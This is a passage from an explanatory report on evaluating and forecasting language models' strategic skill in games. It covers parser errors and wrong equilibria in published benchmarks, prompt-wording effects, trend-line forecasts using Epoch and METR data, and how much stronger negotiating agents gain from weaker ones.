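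The recall result comes from a small model, so it may not apply to large ones. Frontier models in GENSTRAT chose a zero-regret move in more than 90% of decisions in newly invented games, which they can't have remembered. A Qwen 3.5 model finished second from last in that tournament, so the two studies don't conflict. The matrix test requires probabilities close to equilibrium, whereas GENSTRAT's score assigns zero regret to any move that the equilibrium strategy sometimes uses. The frontier models in GENSTRAT were poor at randomising, so they might do less well on anonymous matrices than their tournament results suggest.

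Nie and colleagues also ran a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which averaged about 1 percent. Only 8 percent of its replies were in the required format, so they don't treat the score as a measure of its reasoning. Someone who plotted scores against model size without checking the replies would conclude that the larger model was the worse strategist.

### Empty replies that became moves

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report finding this kind of error in a paper they had already published. They reexamined the raw transcripts of 1,855 games that seven models had played in February 2026. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), including any hidden reasoning. Models that reason at length often used up the limit before answering and returned nothing. The parser, the program that reads replies, then filled in a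 fixed move without any warning.

The parser distorted the scores of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the most. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 78 percent of its replies were empty, and the parser recorded each one as a defection. Most of the other models kept cooperating, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff in the game. Kimi K2 therefore beat them by failing to answer, and the first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the parser replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid, half the item's value. Almost 89 percent of Kimi K2's bids came from this rule, so it looked like a nearly perfect bidder.

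The fault also distorted the scores of models that had answered properly. In a bluffing game, 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's moves and 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's were the parser's default move, which is never a bluff. Wins over these two models raised the others' ratings by 43 to 176 points. The published ratings of all seven models spanned 626 points. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the two and recalculated, the ratings of the remaining five spanned 136 points.

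A newer version, Kimi K2.5, answered normally within the same limit. A trend line through the two versions would appear to show a change in strategy, when the main change was that the newer model answered. This kind of error can raise or lower a reasoning model's score, depending on which move the parser fills in.

### The wrong equilibrium

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that their first version had compared the models with the wrong equilibrium. In the bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also decides which claims to challenge. A challenger who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, and one who is wrong loses 2 points to the honest player. The original analysis used different payoffs from the ones the models played for, and concluded that a player holding 1, 2 or 3 should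 bluff 34 percent of the time.

In the exact solution for the game as played, a player with a 1 always bluffs and claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 always bluffs and claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. Players holding 1, 2 or 3 therefore bluff two thirds of the time. This solution is stable because challenging has no average gain or loss. For example, a claim of 6 comes from an honest 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/12, so it is a bluff one time in three. Challenging it earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so the opponent has no reason to challenge more or less often.

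The correction changes which models appear to bluff at close to the equilibrium rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini were the closest to the old figure and are the furthest from the new one:

| Model | Bluffing rate with a 1, 2 or 3 | Distance from 0.340 | Distance from 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
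| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

A bluffing rate close to two thirds isn't evidence of equilibrium play. Claude Haiku bluffed with half of its 1s, 82 percent of its 2s and 88 percent of its 3s, although at equilibrium a player never bluffs with a 3. For every language model with reliable replies, a single fixed bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried.

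The two faults also combined to produce a misleading result. The parser's defaults, which were never bluffs, pulled the average recorded bluffing rate down to 0.344 by the last two rounds. This was almost exactly the mistaken target of 0.340, so the first version reported that the models had converged on equilibrium. Among real replies, the bluffing rate in those rounds was 0.515.

### The wording of the game

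Pechon-Elkins and Chun also described the bluffing game in three ways, with the same payoffs each time. One presented it as a game of claims and challenges, another used formal academic language, and the third listed only the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku each played ten games against copies of themselves under each description.

| Model | Game story | Formal | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
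| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Claude Haiku bluffs about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini under the first description, but GPT-4o-mini bluffs at least as often as Claude Haiku under the other two. A comparison using only one description would have made the difference look like a stable trait of the models.

The reason for GPT-4o-mini's jump is unclear. Only the game story used the word "bluff", which may have made bluffing less likely. The other two descriptions displayed the range of allowed claims in every round, which may have encouraged higher claims. The first version of the paper reported a bluffing rate of zero for both models under both alternative descriptions, because the analysis program failed to find the data and recorded this as no bluffing.

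Researchers can design tests to remove some of these effects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment on 38 games in which the options are named with neutral pairs of letters, chosen afresh for each trial, and their order is shuffled. This prevents a model from choosing an option because of its name, but it doesn't remove the effect of the rest of the description, which changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour.

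### Familiar games with new payoffs

Another way to test for recall is to keep a famous game's appearance and change its payoffs. A model that relies on memory will then play the old solution. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), an early example, doubled the stakes in rock-paper-scissors when paper meets rock. This moves the equilibrium from equal probabilities to 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors, but the model responded much as it had to the ordinary game.

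Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, and tripled the same stakes. The new equilibrium is 1/5 rock, 1/5 paper and 3/5 scissors. A player who still chooses each move with equal probability loses, on average, two thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. The stronger models adjusted better, but many models stayed close to equal probabilities. Swapping the names of the moves caused fewer problems, and those were mostly in weaker models such as Mistral Large.

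Total points would not have revealed this failure, because two copies of the same model score zero on average against each other no matter how they play. The failure shows up only in how often a model picks each move, or in its losses to an opponent that exploits it.

Their other change was less informative. They gave the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a player who cooperates. Many models then cooperated, which Georgousis and colleagues interpret as adaptation. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated in every round with copies of themselves under the original payoffs, so cooperating under the new payoffs would not show that they had read them. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, which had defected much more, remained cautious. That isn't clearly a mistake, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium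 of the stag hunt. To be a good test of recall, a changed game needs a single solution that differs from the original's.

### Tests fit for a trend line

Newly generated games with exact solutions are best for measuring the trend, provided the same program runs the game and gives the solver its payoffs. Models can't rely on recall in these games, and the solution is based on the payoffs the models played for. Famous games are unsuitable because a model's score may improve only because it has read more. Rates of bluffing or cooperation don't measure competence, since neither a higher nor a lower rate is better in itself.

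Exploitability has an advantage over tournament ratings because it depends only on the game and the strategies under test. A rating also depends on the opponents, so Kimi K2's empty replies raised the scores of other models. But researchers can compute exploitability only for games small enough to solve, and the best models already play most of those nearly perfectly. For harder games, forecasters have to use ratings, which are comparable over time only if some of the same older models play in every edition of the tournament under unchanged settings.

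Evaluators should score first answers and report how many replies the parser could not read. For comparison, they should also publish the scores of simple rules, such as always choosing the option with the best worst case. Each model should play the same game under several descriptions. If scores vary more between descriptions than between model generations, the difference between generations isn't evidence of progress.

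## How far ahead can a trend line be extended?

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If each flagship counts as a generation, that is three generations in six months, and three more at the same pace would arrive by March 2027. Developers choose how to number their models and when to release them, so a forecast for "three generations ahead" is too vague without a date. The forecasts below are for March 2027.

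To extend a trend, a forecaster chooses a horizontal axis and a measure, fits a line, checks it against models left out of the fit, and states the margin of error.

### The axis and the measure

Release date is the easiest axis to use because it is public, but it can't be used to predict when the pace might change. Training compute, the amount of processing used to train a model, is closer to a cause of progress. However, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a line against compute alone mixes the effects of compute and software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, separates them statistically.

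A third option is a general capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Globaia, which charts the index, notes that its scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between two models is meaningful. Past scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch refits the index. A forecaster who uses this axis must also forecast the index itself, which adds a second source of error.

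Each measure on the vertical axis has its own weakness:

| Measure | What goes wrong when a line extends it |
|---|---|
| Chip margin | Players close to equilibrium win little from one another, however good they are |
| Elo rating (a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one) | The number depends on which opponents are in the pool |
| Error rate in solved games | It cannot fall below zero, and it exists only for games small enough to solve |
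| Reasoning depth | The test sets the maximum, and a deeper choice may not be a better one |
| Longest or hardest game a model can play well | It has no ceiling, but someone has to keep building and solving harder games |

### Ratings that move with the pool

GPT-5.4's estimated strength in the GENSTRAT tournament depends on which models are included in the ranking. It scores +0.86 chips when only the nine spring models are ranked, +0.64 with all twelve models, and +0.41 with all but Llama 3.3. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated all three scores from largely the same matches.

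The differences come from the rule that the strengths must average zero. The three models added in September have strengths of +0.72, +0.63 and +0.45, or +1.80 in total, so the nine spring models must now add up to −1.80, which lowers each of them by about 0.20. Removing Llama, which has a strength of −2.56, has a similar effect, because the remaining eleven models must then average zero without it.

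A trend line should plot each model's lead over an older model that stays in every edition, because differences between models are more stable than the best score. The best score fell from +0.86 in spring to +0.72 in September, which could look like a decline in the frontier. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 is 0.08 chips in the full ranking and 0.09 without Llama.

Even these differences assume that margins add up across opponents. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.84 chips and was level with GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 should have beaten Claude Fable 5.1 by about as much, but it lost by 0.44. That loss comes from only 80 paired deals, though, and Shadarevian and colleagues found that 41 of the 47 pairs that met followed the ranking and that none of the exceptions was statistically significant.

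### A fit with a held-out model

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on its own index when they were released, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year. To get a range for the next record-setting model, Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and added the typical scatter of models around it. The range therefore accounts for both uncertainty in the slope and the chance that the model is unusually good or bad.

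The trend line was fitted without GPT-6 Astra, so that model is a fair test of it. For early September 2026, the line predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90 percent range of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra at about 167, well inside that range.

An earlier line did much worse. Epoch's fit for models that do not reason at length rises only 6 points a year. The top of its 90 percent range was about 139 at the end of 2024, but OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored 142.7. Extending the old line to September 2026 gives about 145, which is some 22 points too low, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The old range accounted for ordinary scatter but could not account for a new training method.

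### The worked forecast in chips

GPT-5.4 scored +0.64 and GPT-6 Astra +0.72. The simplest forecast adds another 0.08, giving +0.80 for March 2027 against the same pool.

The uncertainty is much larger than the gain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95 percent range for the difference between them runs from about −0.15 to +0.31. The forecast is twice GPT-6 Astra's score minus GPT-5.4's, so it doubles any error in GPT-6 Astra's score. The forecast's 95 percent range runs from +0.37 to +1.23. At the bottom of that range the future model would be weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at the top it would lead GPT-6 Astra by about half a chip, nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 2.5 Pro. This range covers only measurement error and assumes that the straight line is correct.

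The trend also depends on which games are included. On the easiest third of games, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.24 lower than GPT-5.4, and on the hardest third it scored 0.24 higher. Extending a separate trend line for each group would imply that OpenAI's flagship models will keep getting worse at easy games and better at hard ones. The decline on easy games probably comes from a few bluffs that weak opponents called, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

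### The worked forecast with the capability index

The index offers another route, because it covers most of the spring models. The table pairs each model's index score with its strength in the ranking of spring models alone. (It leaves out DeepSeek V3.1, which has no entry, and Qwen 3.5, which has several.)

| Model | Epoch index | Strength among the spring models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | +0.86 |
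| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 145.8 | +0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 145.2 | −0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 | +0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 127.4 | −2.37 |

A straight line through the first six models gives 0.062 chips per index point. GPT-6 Astra is about 10.5 points above GPT-5.4, so it should lead by about 0.65 chips. Including Llama in the fit makes the line steeper and raises the predicted lead to 1.15 chips. The measured lead is 0.08 chips, and both predictions fall outside its range.

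Easy games, where the top models all play about equally well, explain only part of this miss. On the eight hardest games, the same calculation predicts a lead of about 1.5 chips, but the measured lead is 0.3, with a range of roughly −0.4 to +1.0.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the index, ten points above Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet its successor Claude Fable 5.1 only tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tournament. The line fitted well in spring because it covered both weak and strong models. Among the strongest models, those with a ten-point lead on the index have so far won almost no extra chips. One possible reason is that index gains can come from other skills, such as mathematics and programming. Another is that two near-equilibrium players can't win much from each other even in hard games. The tournament can't distinguish between these explanations,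 because the hard games are too large to solve.

### Three fits to the error rate

Error rates avoid the problem of a changing pool. In the hardest third of GENSTRAT's solved games, frontier models as a group made a damaging mistake in 7 percent of decisions, while GPT-6 Astra did so in at most 1.4 percent. If the group figure is typical of a flagship model in March 2026, the error rate fell by at least 5.6 percentage points in three generations.

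Extending a straight line lowers the error rate by another 5.6 points, to −4.2 percent, which is impossible. The line reaches zero in mid-October 2026, before the next generation is likely to arrive.

A log-odds fit extends the trend in the ratio of good moves to errors, so the forecast error rate can approach zero but never fall below it. The ratio grew by a factor of 5.3, from about 13 to 1 for the spring models to 70 to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. Growth by the same factor again would give 373 to 1, or an error rate of 0.27 percent.

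The third method makes use of how hard the games are. From the easiest third of games to the hardest, the ratio of good moves to errors fell from 49 to 13 for frontier models and from 8.1 to 2.2 for the weakest ones. Both groups lost the same factor, about 3.7, although they started from very different levels. If each further step in difficulty also divides the ratio by 3.7, the fit gives error rates for games harder than any that researchers have scored:

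| Error rate (percent) | Hardest third of solved games | One step harder | Two steps harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, spring 2026 | 7 (measured) | 22 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1.4 (measured, upper limit) | 5 | 16 |
| Three generations later, March 2027 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.5 |

The log-odds and difficulty fits give similar results for the games already solved. But the log-odds fit seems to imply that errors will disappear, while the difficulty fit implies that a future model will still make a damaging move about once in 28 decisions on sufficiently hard games. That error rate would matter in a negotiation or conflict with many moves.

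These forecasts rest on very little data. GPT-6 Astra made 3,809 moves across the 50 games, or about 76 per game, and the hardest third contains only two solved games. An error rate of 1.4 percent is therefore about two bad moves out of 150. If there had been one bad move instead of two, the log-odds forecast for March 2027 would be 0.06 percent, and with four it would be 1 percent. The starting point is also uncertain, since most frontier models other than GPT-6 Astra had error rates between 5 and 13 percent.

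### Power laws for AlphaZero

Extrapolation has worked well for game-playing programs in more tightly controlled experiments. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents were modeled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Jones found that the strength agents reached with a fixed amount of compute fell predictably as the board grew, so experiments on small boards could forecast results on larger boards, which take more compute to obtain. He also found that an agent given ten times more training compute could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play.

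Neumann and Gros (2022) did similar work on Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. Playing strength rose as a power law of network size when compute was plentiful, and as a power law of compute when the network was the best size for the compute available. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. The exponents were nearly identical in the two games.

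These experiments kept the algorithm the same and changed only size, compute or the board, but successive language models differ in data, training method and reasoning effort at once. The Hex result is still encouraging for the difficulty fit, because it shows that difficulty can affect performance in a regular way and not only add noise.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has the best-known trend line in the field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model that relates its probability of success to that duration. The model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. This is a version of the difficulty fit, with human time as the unit of difficulty.

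The original estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, put the more recent growth at about a factor of ten a year. At that rate, a forecast that extended the original line would have been too low by a factor of about three after one year.

METR has also revised its measurements, enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 changed from 165 days to 131, and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Two years after that release, the old figures would give a horizon of about 104 hours and the new ones about 254. Most of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time.

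Time horizon estimates are weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take humans 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate under the old suite and is still 2.3 times under the new one.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a mistake in the fitting method. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less, which changed the slope of the trend line as well as its height. The error was larger for recent models because they pass most of the tasks, so the point where they would start to fail has to be extrapolated. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.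 GENSTRAT's solved games have the same problem at their upper end, where GPT-6 Astra rarely fails.

### Breaks and the people who missed them

The two kinds of trend also sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and developers' greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

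Whether a trend appears to bend depends partly on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before looking for a break, because steady doubling is a straight line on a log scale but looks like an acceleration on the raw scale.

Expert judgement hasn't been a safe alternative to extending trend lines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, judged in 2026 that the typical expert's forecasts were substantially too low in light of recent benchmark results. That finding concerns general capability, and no comparable record exists for forecasts of strategic skill.

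### What could bend the line

Self-play, in which copies of a model play one another and learn from the results, could suddenly lift a model's strategic competence far above a trend line fitted to models trained without it. The small model that Nie and colleagues trained made a similar jump in four hours, but it learned from a solver's answers, which exist only for small games. Self-play needs only rules and a score. A generator like GENSTRAT's can supply as many games as a developer wants, so the tool that measures progress could also be used to train models.

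More self-play doesn't always produce better play. In the two-by-two game from the first section, suppose each player best-responds to the other's latest move. The row player picks the first row, the column player answers with right, the row player switches to the second row, the column player switches to left, and the row player returns to the first row. This cycle can repeat forever. If each player instead best-responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, the averages settle at the equilibrium mix of 2/5. Averaging is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in games in general, and a bargaining game may have many equilibria for the players to settle on.

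Limits on compute could cause progress to fall below the trend line. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute spending. While that share is small, a developer can multiply spending on reinforcement learning several times without raising the total budget much. After that, the spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. If recent gains in strategic play also came from scaling up reinforcement learning, they should slow at about the same time.

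Games also become harder to solve as they get longer. The time a computer needs to solve a two-player zero-sum game grows moderately with the size of the game, but the size grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If both players choose among three options in every round, each extra round multiplies the number of possible histories by nine. A player that calculated exhaustively would need about nine times the compute for each extra round, so exponential growth in compute would produce only linear growth in the length of game it could solve. Skilled players, such as poker programs, use approximations instead, but these can fail in unfamiliar games.

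Outside zero-sum games, the obstacle is more basic. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium in general belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Chen and Deng had shown that this holds even with two players. These are worst-case results, and many practical games are easier. They also limit how accurately an agent can compute an equilibrium more than how much advantage it can gain over an opponent. If the payoffs are listed in a table, an agent can find the best response to a known strategy in one pass through it, so it can exploit an opponent even in a game whose equilibrium neither of them could compute.

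### How much weight a line can bear

Epoch AI is the clearest example of an organisation that extends trends, although it calls its own projection a "naive forecast". The case for extending them is that Epoch's line held when GPT-6 Astra arrived, and that experts who relied on judgement have mostly guessed too low. The LessWrong essay goes further, citing the recent pace as support for artificial general intelligence in about three years, though its author expects that pace to slow.

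Much of the case against extending the trend line far ahead comes from METR's own work. Its line shifted with new tasks and again with a corrected fit, and its highest measurements are the least reliable. A straight line through the earlier models also failed to predict the 2024 break in the trend. These objections don't mean that progress will be slower than the line, since the two known surprises were upward.

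Extending the trend in the general index by a few months seems reasonable. Epoch's 90 percent range for January 2027 is about ten points wide, or roughly nine months of progress at the current rate. For strategic strength, the published data don't support extending a trend by even one model generation. The chip scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra don't establish that strength improved, and the lines fitted to their error rates differ most in their predictions for hard games. A usable trend would need data from several more flagship models, and solved games on which the best model still makes mistakes.

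## What does a more capable agent win from a weaker one?

How much an agent gains from being more strategically skilled depends on the game and the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, it can win more than the game's value only if its opponent makes mistakes, and the widest margins in the GENSTRAT tournament were against weak models such as Llama 3.3. If opponents improve along with the leader, the leader has less to win, even if its own skill keeps growing.

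### The most that skill can win in a bargain

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for an item and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they divide a surplus of 40. At a price of 80, each gains 20. If a more skilled seller raises the price to 90, the seller gains 30, or three quarters of the surplus, and the buyer gains 10. A price increase of only an eighth has halved the buyer's gain. However skilled the seller is, they can't gain more than 40, because the buyer would refuse any price above 100.

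This limit holds only if the buyer's agent can recognise a bad deal. At a price of 105, the seller would gain 45 and the buyer would lose 5. Weak models sometimes accept such deals.

Two perfect negotiators would not necessarily split the surplus evenly. In Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, the parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. Suppose each round reduces that value by 10 percent for the buyer and 60 percent for the seller. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side as much as it could get by refusing and proposing next. If *x* is the buyer's share when the buyer proposes and *y* is the seller's share when the seller proposes, then 1 − *x* = 0.4*y* and 1 − *y* = 0.9*x*. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.94, so a buyer who proposes first takes 37.50 of the 40 and pays 62.50. Both sides bargain perfectly, but the buyer gets more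 because the buyer loses less by waiting. An uneven split is therefore evidence of unequal skill only if the two sides were otherwise in equal positions.

### When more ability lowers the payoff

An agent's extra ability can also hurt it once others respond to that ability. Suppose a supplier is deciding whether to deal with a buying agent, and the contract has a loophole. The table gives the agent's payoff first, then the supplier's.

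| | Supplier deals | Supplier stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to the terms | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent uses the loophole | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that can find the loophole does at least as well by using it, whatever the supplier does. The supplier expects this and stays away, so the agent earns 0. An agent that can't find the loophole earns 2, provided the supplier knows this.

In *Rethinking Scaling Laws for Learning in Strategic Environments*, Handina and Mazumdar (2024) compare models by expressivity, the range of strategies or predictions that a model can represent. Their theorem covers two-player games with smooth, convex losses and a single equilibrium that is not Pareto optimal, which means that some other outcome would be better for one player and no worse for the other. In such a game, a player can always get a better result at the new equilibrium by ruling out some of its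 own options. A player at equilibrium is already best-responding, so a small change in its action has almost no direct effect on its own loss, while the other player's response can reduce that loss much more. Ruling out the original action commits the player to the change.

In one of Handina and Mazumdar's examples, a company trains a classifier on data from people who object to its use of certain personal features. If the company uses those features anyway, a fraction of the people send random noise. For illustration, suppose a larger model that uses all the features is 95 percent accurate on a yes-or-no question, and a smaller one that uses only the accepted features is 85 percent accurate. With a fraction *a* of the data turned to noise, the larger model's accuracy is 95 − 45*a* percent, which is below 85 once *a* exceeds about 22 percent. When Handina and Mazumdar ran a version with neural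 networks, the larger model also got worse as more people responded strategically.

The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, where every outcome is Pareto optimal because one player's gain is the other's loss. Haggling over a single price is similar if the parties agree at once, since no other price would be better for both. The theorem matters where both parties can lose, for example through delay or mistrust. It also shows only that a helpful restriction exists, and an agent may not know enough about the other side's losses to find it.

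Small models sometimes beat larger ones in practice, though probably for other reasons. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) had eight small and mid-sized models play one another in five games and scored each by its net gain. The table shows two families, IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama.

| Model | Chicken | Colonel Blotto | Cournot duopoly | Stag hunt | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
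| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | 93.8 | 75.2 | 63.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Granite 4.1, 30 billion | 87.0 | 74.0 | 48.6 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 88.4 | 74.8 | 69.8 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 78.2 | 73.2 | 65.7 | 79.3 | 83.7 |

The smaller model leads in every game. Its lead is smallest in Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among battlefields. Of the five games, this is the closest to zero-sum. The result seems to fit the theorem's prediction, but each match lasted one round, so opponents could not learn a model's limits and respond to them. Cost probably matters more. The paper reports net gain alongside utility and cost, so a small model may lead partly because it costs less to run.

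### A larger surplus, divided less evenly

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiations with over 30 language models. The agents divided a set of items, settled the terms of a treaty or chose which shared projects to fund. As capability rose, the two sides together got more of the available surplus, and the stronger agents took more of it from the weaker ones. The shift from roughly fair to exploitative play occurs among current frontier models.

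To call a share exploitative, researchers need a standard of fairness. A Princeton undergraduate thesis of the same name, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution for the items and the treaty, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the price example, that deal is a price of 80, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400. At 90 the product is only 30 × 10 = 300, so a seller who gets 90 has taken more than a fair share. For the shared projects, the standard is that each party pays according to how much it values the project.

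The two accounts differ on the treaty game. In the thesis, signs of exploitation are strongest in the item-division and treaty games, while the main problem in the shared-budget game is coordination when money is short. Zhang and colleagues' later summary describes treaty bargaining as the game that stays most stable when agents differ in capability. The ranking of games may therefore depend on the models or measure used, and a forecast shouldn't rely on it. The later work also finds that more capability doesn't always produce better results when competition is high. In the thesis, preliminary games with more than two players suggest that a capable agent can keep or even increase its advantage, partly by forming coalitions.

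Zhang and colleagues rank models' capability by their LMArena leaderboard scores. A forum post, *what is lmarena actually measuring*, suggests that these scores may reward persuasiveness more than intelligence. If so, part of the measured advantage could come from persuasive writing, which would help in a negotiation but wouldn't be evidence of better strategic reasoning.

The weaker side can lose even when the surplus grows. Suppose an upgrade to the seller's agent raises the surplus from 36 to 40 and the seller's share from half to three quarters. The seller's gain rises from 18 to 30, and the buyer's falls from 18 to 10. With a quarter share, the buyer would break even only if the surplus doubled to 72. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent may still leave someone worse off.

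### How large the effects are in a wholesale contract

Liang and Xu (2026) measured both effects in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their game, a seller makes goods for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for 60. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. When demand averages 80, an order of 80 units creates an expected surplus of about 2,160, while an order of 60 creates about 1,795. When models made the first offer as sellers, they proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand.

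Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played against copies of themselves. The flagship models captured 98.9 percent of the maximum surplus, the mid-tier models 96.4 percent and the baseline models, which are a generation older, 91.0 percent. Both sides had the same ability, so these results reflect the agents' absolute ability and not a gap between them. Most of the baseline models' shortfall came from two models that don't reason at length, GPT-4o-mini at 84.6 percent and Qwen2.5-14B at 89.8 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same tier, reached 98.7 percent.

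The weak models also made deals that break the limit in the price example. In 19.2 percent of the baseline models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract with a negative expected profit, although its prompt prohibited this. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-tier models, zero for flagships and 36.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. In most of these deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, so a stronger opponent could have profited without using any tactics.

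The more capable flagship models took an average of 3.25 rounds to reach agreement and baseline models took 2.75, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When Liang and Xu accounted for the value lost to delay, the flagships' lead disappeared, and both tiers captured about 65 percent of the surplus. If delay reduces the surplus, better agents may lose through longer bargaining what they gain from better contracts.

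To study a gap in ability, the researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and had each model play both buyer and seller. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in percent.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2 | 37.9 |

The stronger model does better whether it buys or sells. The buyer's share is 17 points higher when the buyer is the stronger model than when the seller is. In the price example, this lowers the price from about 86 to about 79. GPT-5.2 earned its extra profit as a seller by holding out 0.43 rounds longer. Mixed pairs were as efficient as matched pairs, so the weaker side's smaller share was not offset by a larger total.

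The seller's model matters more than the buyer's in this table. Upgrading the seller moves the split by 7 to 14 points, and upgrading the buyer moves it by 3 to 10. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found the same asymmetry in consumer price negotiations, where larger models also got better prices in both roles.

Liang and Xu conclude that capability determines how much value the agents create, while the split depends on their patience. The four factors in their analysis explain only about 15 percent of the total variation in the buyer's share. Of that explained variation, they attribute 90 percent to how patient the prompt told each side to be and 8 percent to capability. These figures come from games in which every model faced a copy of itself, so they can't show how a capability gap affects the split. The separate pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini is better evidence on gaps, but it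 covers only one pair of models.

Their comparison of flagships from different companies shows that a model's tier is a poor guide to what it will win. Each flagship bought from and sold to the other two. (Liang and Xu's results for each pair imply the figure for Qwen3-Max as a buyer.)

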